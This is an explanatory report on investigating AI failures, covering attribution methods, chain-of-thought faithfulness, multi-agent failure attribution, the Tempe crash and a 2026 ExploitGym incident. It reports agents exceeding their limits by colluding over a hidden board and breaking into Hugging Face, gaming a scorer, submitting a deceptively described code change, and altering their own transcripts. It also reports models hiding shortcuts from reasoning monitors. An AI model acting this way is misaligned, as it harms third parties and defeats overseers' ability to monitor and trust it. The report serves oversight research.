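
summed over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and all the rest have the values of a comparison input, called the baseline. The second bracket is the difference that feature i makes when someone adds it to S. The score averages this difference over all the orders in which one could switch the features from their baseline values to their actual ones.

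Suppose a model outputs 1 ("delete") only if a folder is both old and large, and 0 otherwise. It receives an old, large folder, so both features are 1. With two features, each weight in the formula is ½.

| | Baseline (0, 0): a new, small folder | Baseline (0, 1): a new, large folder |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature switched | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only age switched | 0 | 1 |
| Output with only size switched | 0 | 0 |
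| Output with both switched | 1 | 1 |
| Score for age | ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½ | ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1 |
| Score for size | ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½ | ½ · 0 + ½ · 0 = 0 |

Both sets of scores are correct. If the baseline is a new, small folder, this folder differs in age and size, and the model would not have deleted it without both differences. If the baseline is a new, large folder, this folder differs only in age, so the scores attribute the deletion entirely to age. A reader who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which comparison the scores describe.

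SHAP usually takes its baseline from the training data. Another popular tool, Integrated Gradients, usually uses a single baseline, such as an entirely black image. Calculating exact Shapley scores for 20 features means evaluating about a million combinations, so the software has to approximate the scores for images and long texts, which have many more features.

### What a positive score implies

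*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature doesn't matter. People often make both inferences. The results cover every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

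When a model has only one input, completeness alone determines that input's score. The two-unit network from earlier outputs x when x is between 0 and 3, and 12 − 3x when x is above 3. Its output at a baseline of 0 is 0, so the score always equals the output.

| Input | Score | Effect of raising the input slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | The output rises |
| 3.5 | +1.5 | The output falls |
| 4 | 0 | The output falls |

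When the input is 3.5, the score has the wrong sign for deciding which way to move the input. When the input is 4, the score is zero, although the output falls by 3 for each unit the input increases. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, is correctly −3 in both cases.

The general theorem imagines a user who looks at a feature's score and decides whether the model's output rises or falls with that feature. Let p be the user's lowest chance of being right about any rising model, and q the lowest chance for any falling one. For a family of models as flexible as neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

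p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives p = q = ½, so no way of reading the scores has a better guarantee than a coin toss. For any behaviour near the input and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both. This is possible because the score also depends on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input, and the model can do almost anything in between.

This matters when people act on the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, which Shapley values alone can't establish.

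The theorem concerns worst-case models, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. They prove that the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the formulas in a simple one-input family. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these changes little better than guessing. Simpler methods, including the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

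As a remedy, they suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. For example, an investigator can raise an applicant's income and rerun the model to see whether the loan decision changes. This takes more computation than reading a score, and it answers only the question the investigator thought to ask. It also requires access to the model, which outsiders may not have.

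### Maps that hardly depend on the model

For images, attribution tools usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared a network trained on correct labels with one that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. If a map for a medical scan stays the same when the model is trained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

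Maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that gives cleaner pictures, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The Guided BackProp maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a trained model.

The maps from Integrated Gradients were more confusing. They still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have accepted an explanation of a network that no longer recognised birds.

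*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that these results depend on the choice of images. If a picture contains one handwritten digit on a blank background, an untrained network's saliency map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there. The trained network's map should highlight it too, so the two maps can match even if the method works.

They therefore built tasks in which they knew what a correct map would look like. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. With Guided BackProp, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, whereas an untrained network's map highlighted both photographs, so Guided BackProp can depend on the model after all. The plain gradient showed the same difference.

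The two studies are compatible. Guided BackProp sometimes reveals what a network has learned, but on ordinary photographs its map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a useful method must depend on the model, but they consider this too low a standard for choosing between methods. Before using a saliency map, an investigator would do better to test the method on a similar task with a known answer.

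### When explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one tool on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One had seen two tools disagree about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan denial.

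The researchers measured disagreement in several ways. The simplest is the share of features that appear in both tools' lists of the k most important features. If two top-five lists have only two features in common, the agreement is 2/5, or 0.4. They compared six tools on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across different types of model.

They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite tool, or didn't know how to decide. Some conflicts may not be real, since tools with different baselines make different comparisons, but users need to know this to avoid treating one tool as wrong.

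*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation tools agree more often. This could reduce confusion for users, but two tools can agree on a wrong explanation. Investigators also can't use the method after an incident, because they have to explain the model that was running at the time.

A different kind of disagreement appears when a developer retrains a model. Take the two soldier detectors from earlier, whose training images always showed rifles and camouflage jackets together. One ended up with a weight of 0.7 for the rifle and 0.3 for the jacket, and the other with 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose someone wants a single ranking of the two features that has three properties:

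- it is faithful, so it matches the weights of whichever detector it explains
- it is stable, so it stays the same after retraining
- it is complete, so it always ranks one feature above the other.

A faithful ranking puts the rifle first for one detector and the jacket first for the other, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking keeps the same order for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Calling it a tie avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this result for features that vary together.

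The result is a bigger problem for a regulator than for an accident investigator, who has one fixed model and can do without a stable explanation. A regulator who approves a lender's explanation of its credit model may find that the explanation no longer holds after the next retraining, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

### Tracing 36 + 59

Attribution scores connect the input with the output but leave out the steps between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to recover those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time. They used attribution graphs, each a diagram of the internal steps a model takes to get from one prompt to its response.

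1. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement model whose parts, called features, are easier to interpret. These are internal features, such as one that responds to mentions of Texas, and there are 30 million of them.
2. They run the prompt through both models and add "error nodes" for the differences. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size indicates how much the replacement misses.
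3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, then remove the weak links.
4. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because they changed the supposed intermediate step and got the predicted answer.

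For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. The approximate path adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the method schools teach, and the arithmetic is correct. But the graph for this conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit features as before.

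Tracing often gives much less than this. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them, so in one example the graph missed a crucial interaction.

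Tests in the original model leave some uncertainty. A graph may contain a chain of effects that exists only in the replacement model, and some tests would succeed even then because of how the researchers run them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. In one test on 25 random poems, they activated features for a planned rhyme, either "rabbit" or "green", before the model wrote a line. The line ended with the planned word in 70% of cases.

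This method could help an investigator if the harmful action came from a single recognisable step. But an agent's run may involve thousands of tokens, and each graph covers the choice of only one, so the investigator would first have to find the few tokens where the run went wrong. The 2026 arithmetic studies described earlier also covered only short answers.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

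Even a successful test doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Suppose a network contains two units that both switch on only when a folder is old and large, and the network outputs "delete" if either is on. One researcher keeps the first unit, removes the second, and finds that the behaviour is unchanged. Another keeps only the second and finds the same. The two researchers have found different circuits, meaning parts of the network that each reproduce the behaviour by themselves.

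In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how often a network's behaviour has more than one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation met the usual standards. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several fitted, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity.

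These networks are tiny, and nobody can list all the candidate circuits for a large language model. Researchers studying a large model normally find one circuit and stop, so it is hard to know how many others would have passed the same tests.

How much this matters depends on what an investigator wants to know. In the folder example, both circuits imply that the network would have kept a new folder, and that may be all the investigator needs. The choice of circuit matters more for repairs, because the network will still delete folders if a developer removes only the first unit. Two circuits can also match on every input that researchers tested but differ on an unfamiliar one.

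### Asking the model

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest why the model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, most of which describe carrying the 1. But it learns to add through whatever weight changes reduce its errors, so its explanation may not match its method.

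An accurate self-report would need introspection, meaning that it depends on the internal state it describes. This is stricter than being correct, because another model that had never added 36 and 59 could probably also have said that someone does it by carrying the 1. To show introspection, researchers would have to change the internal state and find that the report changes with it, or show that the model can predict something about itself that other models can't.

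Some evidence suggests that models have limited self-knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of simple circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how much the model knows. But Moran and Whiting found that a model's predictions of its own success reveal little about its particular strengths. A model may therefore represent that it knows an answer without having access to how it produced it.

The same problem affects agents. Summer Yue's email agent, for example, admitted after the deletions that it had violated her instruction. This admission would be evidence about the cause only if the agent were less likely to make it when the software had lost the instruction before the deletions began.

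### What chains of thought leave out

A chain of thought has an advantage over a later explanation because the model writes it before acting and then uses it as input, so it can be part of what causes the action. Schoen and colleagues showed this by altering the reasoning, which changed what the models did.

How much a model's written reasoning influences its answer probably depends on the task. A model that multiplies two ten-digit numbers step by step needs its intermediate results, so changing one of them should change the answer. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so any working it includes may have no effect on the answer.

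Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions a known influence on its answer, such as a planted hint that points to a wrong answer. They ask the same question with and without the hint and look for cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint influenced those answers, so a complete account of the reasoning should mention it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses 10,506 answers from 12 open-weight reasoning models, each answer influenced by a misleading hint. These models produce a thinking text before the visible answer, and the study checked both for any acknowledgement of the hint.

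| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone with the thinking text could find an acknowledgement in nearly 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for someone with only the answers. This is a good reason for operators to store the thinking text. The difference varied greatly by model and hint. For some combinations, over 90% of influenced answers had the acknowledgement only in the thinking text.

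These figures probably make the thinking text look more complete than it would be in a real investigation, because the researchers had planted the hint and knew what to search for. An investigator who doesn't know what influenced a model can't tell whether the reasoning has left it out. Mentioning a hint is also less than disclosing reliance on it, since the text could mention the hint and reject it while the model's answer still follows it.

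### When training changes the reasoning text

How a developer trains a model also affects whether its chain of thought is informative. A developer might penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The model can then avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results for this run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common.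 The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the model's reasoning had become. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, from 100 to 126. The shortcuts the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have recorded a 10% drop, even though the total rose by about a quarter.

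Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though it comes from one pair of runs. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

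Some models may be able to keep things out of their reasoning without such training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points to results on CoTControl, a benchmark for how well models can control what they write in their chains of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model, and Gemini models in general scored higher than OpenAI's. This ability makes an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that a model uses it to hide anything. Nobody knew Gemini 3.1 Pro had the ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

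Investigators rely on chains of thought in real cases, at least as a source of leads. To judge how far to trust them, investigators need to know whether training ever rewarded or penalised their content. They can't learn this from reading a chain of thought, and the developer may not have noticed either, as Google's accident shows.

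## How do investigators establish what happened and what caused it?

After a harmful incident, investigators have to combine whatever records, reruns and explanations they can get. They also have to examine the people and equipment around the model, as well as the model itself. This can work well for a car crash that lasts six seconds and leaves a detailed record, but it is much harder when hundreds of agents have worked together for days.

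### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, completed its inquiry 20 months after the collision. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from data that Uber supplied.

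| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Sometimes vehicle, sometimes unknown object | Along that lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
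| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

With 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. The software then held back from braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. By the end of the delay a collision was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

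The table shows why the system reacted so late. Whenever its classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. When a classification lasted long enough for the system to build up a history of her movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

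Investigators could explain all this without knowing why the classifier chose each label. Uber's engineers had designed the system to pass labels and predicted paths from one component to the next, and they had logged both. A language model has no such ready-made intermediate steps with names a person can read.

The speeds also give a rough estimate of which defect mattered more. With 2.6 seconds left, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. In that time the car would have travelled about 26 metres and slowed to 15 m/s. It would then have needed another 15²/(2 × 7), or 16 metres, to stop. The car could therefore have stopped within 42 metres, short of the point of impact, if it had predicted her path correctly at that moment.

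With 1.2 seconds left, braking within the same limits would have reduced the speed at impact only to about 35 mph, even without the one-second delay. The discarded positions therefore probably contributed much more to the crash than the delay did.

### Causes outside the model

NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to her looking at her phone. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show, and video from inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

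It also found several contributing causes at Uber. The company had done too little to assess risks, supervise its operators, or prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It had recently gone from two operators per car to one, and it recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the recordings. The car, a Volvo, came with collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber had these switched off while its own system was driving.

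The other contributing causes were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle tests. The NTSB ruled out operator fatigue, operator intoxication and mechanical faults in the car.

A common way to test a possible cause is to ask whether the harm would still have happened without it. Several causes of the Tempe crash pass this test, since an attentive operator, a second operator, or software that kept a record of where the woman had been might each have prevented her death. To call one cause the probable cause and the rest contributing causes, investigators must also judge what matters most.

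The NTSB makes that judgement to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Finding many causes helps prevention because each one suggests a different safeguard. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent a collision. It also put a second operator back in the car and left Volvo's safety systems on.

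### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

When a run fails, developers want to find the earliest step whose error made the failure inevitable, and the agent that took that step. This is called failure attribution, and it is hardest in multi-agent systems, where several agents divide up a task and pass their results to each other.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turn this into a test. They write Z(τ) for the result of a run τ, where 1 is failure and 0 is success. To test step t, they imagine replacing its action with a correct one. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later ones change so that they follow correctly from the new action. If τₜ is the new run, then step t is a decisive error when

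Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0.

If there are several decisive errors, they choose the earliest.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to whether the system could still have recovered. Suppose several agents are preparing a price quotation. At step 3, one agent copies the wrong price, and at step 5, another agent whose job is to check prices approves it. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects step 3, because a correct price there would have led to success. Chen and colleagues would select step 5, because until then the checker could still have caught the mistake. The choice of rule would therefore affect whether a developer tries to improve the copying or the checking.

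The choice is even less clear when two errors are independent, as they would be if, in the quotation example above, the first agent copied the wrong price and another sent the quotation to the wrong customer.

| What someone corrects | Wrong price, and the checker misses it | Wrong price, and wrong customer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Failure | Failure |
| Only the first error | Success | Failure |
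| Only the second error | Success | Failure |
| Both errors | Success | Success |

With the careless checker, the failure required both errors, so correcting either one prevents it. With the wrong customer, each error was enough to cause the failure, so correcting only one makes no difference, and a simple what-if test would clear both agents. Zhang and colleagues avoid this odd result by letting the later steps change too, so the wrong price counts as decisive only because it came first.

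A failed run may succeed on a second attempt even if nothing has changed, so one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped.

### How well people and models do it

To test whether language models can identify what caused a failure, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled 184 failures by hand, which took a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their first labels. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to judge which was the most serious.

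The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It was best at naming the right agent when it read the whole log at once (53.5% of cases), and best at finding the right step when it went through the log one step at a time (14.2%). Random guessing would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the model was hardly better than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the model almost never found the right step.

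Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes it impossible to reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from its logs. They collected 220 new failures from three agent systems, with complete inputs and a copy of each system that can be run again. The table compares the results, though the two datasets differ in difficulty and the studies used different models and methods.

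| Evidence | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Outputs only (Chen and colleagues) | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace (Chen and colleagues) | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and reruns (Chen and colleagues) | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full traces improved the results much more than reruns did. This is a strong reason to store each agent's inputs, since nobody can add them to a log later. Even so, the best method chose the wrong step two times out of three. All the full-trace figures so far also depend on the investigator knowing the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with a full trace fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

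The methods are more useful for finding patterns across many failures. For one system in Who&When, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first, but not for an investigator who needs the right answer about one serious incident.

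### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. The agents being tested were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

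OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how the investigators worked and what could have gone wrong.

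They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether similar incidents had happened before, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

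Excluding training leaves out what may be the most important cause. OpenAI had trained the main model, an internal research model, to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents using this model were also being trained during a period when agents had an unauthorised message board and internet access. The model may have learned during that training that such access is useful. To test this, researchers would have to train a similar model without the message board and see whether it behaves differently.

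### Checking whether the record is complete

On their first visit, the investigators received about 280 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the attack, so the investigators couldn't tell how much was missing. They also had a copy of the message board, which contained 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files.

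On the second visit, the investigators used the message board to check how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so an account based on them could have missed major events.

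OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators could link 99 to an agent in the transcripts, though they didn't find the exact action for six of these. By the statistical rule used earlier for test failures, one miss in 100 puts the share of messages from missing agents below about 4.7%. METR estimates that its transcripts include slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is lower than the sample suggests because many transcripts have gaps or end too early.

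Investigators can use this kind of check whenever they have two separate records of the same events. It wouldn't reveal activity missing from both. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, such as through files on outside services, though METR believes this was a small share of the total.

Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only obvious, small-scale tests, and would have expected to find some intermediate cases if agents had managed anything more ambitious. But it couldn't rule out more ambitious alterations, because a successful one might leave no trace. An earlier automated search for deception had missed the alterations METR found.

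### Working out when each step happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but not the time of each action. The investigators estimated the action times from messages that happened to include the time, such as a reply from a website. If message 200 showed 12:00 and message 300 showed 12:50, they would place message 260 at 12:30, 60% of the way between.

This assumes that all messages take the same time. If message 210 had started a command that ran for 40 minutes, the true time of message 260 would be about 12:46. To check the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The check overrepresents stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere are probably larger.

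Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect a timeline that covers several days, but they can matter when investigators work out causes, because one agent can only have learned something from another if it acted later. In one case, several agents seemed to have made a discovery before the agent whose version spread, and METR couldn't tell whether they had or whether the times were wrong.

### Using AI to investigate AI

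Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise the transcripts. OpenAI provided the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000.

These AI analysts often made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but had to accept much of the analysis unverified.

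The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that reported this didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

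GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents in it. METR didn't notice it lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed. This uncertainty matters most for the findings about deception. The AI analysts reported that agents often planned how to get past automatic security checks but rarely tried to hide from people. If the analysts were too charitable, the agents could have tried to hide from people more often than reported.

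METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work without AI in the time available. A future inquiry could reduce the risk by using models from several developers and comparing their answers, although different models can make the same errors.

### What the inquiry established

The investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it ruled out the most direct tests of cause, such as giving the same agents solvable tasks and counting how many still tried to cheat. The investigators had to infer causes from records of what the agents did and wrote.

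Some conclusions are well supported because several kinds of evidence agree. The message board and the transcripts both show that hundreds of agents collaborated, shared tools and assigned each other work. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then took part anyway. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually alerted one.

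The evidence about motives is weaker but fairly consistent. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled 97 as seeking either information about the scorer (the program that would mark their work) or direct access to it. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The labels also depend on the agents' chains of thought, which may leave out some of the reasons for an action.

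The agents' interest in the scorer came from a false belief. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had found another way to get the right answers, but thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. The investigators could establish this by comparing what the agents wrote with how OpenAI had set up the test.

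METR also concluded that the test contributed to the incident. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and an impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for other routes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough compute to run for days. The agents shared a software store through which they could notice each other.

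It would be hard to name one decisive step in such an incident. A single agent started the main message board on July 8, but other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. If someone had stopped the main board's founder, the agents might well have gathered on the other board. Changing the conditions that all the agents shared is therefore more likely to prevent such an incident than blocking any one agent's action.

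The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, or whether those agents would have found a way to fool the scorer if they had continued. They are also unsure why agents worried about a scorer reading their actions but didn't worry about it reading their reasoning. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents had never learned to expect that anything would judge their reasoning.

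### OpenAI's control over the inquiry

OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, chose which data to supply, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their private report quoted over 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

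METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies. It also worried that a damaging report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Readers may reasonably suspect that the report is milder than a fully independent one would have been.

METR says that it took no payment apart from the computing credits and that it stands by its conclusions. It also says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to those conclusions. OpenAI's later conduct partly supports this. After the investigators noted gaps in the data in early drafts, the company invited them back and gave them the larger set of transcripts. Outsiders still can't check the conclusions against the full transcripts.

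OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The two accounts broadly agree, but they are only partly independent because OpenAI had drawn on METR's work. METR had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. Some details differ. For example, METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI describes one finding 14, though the two counts may cover different things.

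The NTSB also depended on company data in Tempe, where Uber supplied the recordings. But as a federal agency with a mandate from Congress, it could examine Uber's management and Arizona's oversight as well as the car. The agreement with OpenAI ruled out the equivalent questions about management and oversight.

### Warnings that became clear in hindsight

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems, but nothing at the time linked that activity to Hugging Face.

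OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the connection on July 20, when they compared records. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. OpenAI traces the first message between agents to May 12, when one left a note asking for a missing file. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Staff linked the scan to ExploitGym agents and found that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

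On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the shared software store and made it unavailable. The next day, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. The company blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. On July 8, agents found a new way to leave messages.

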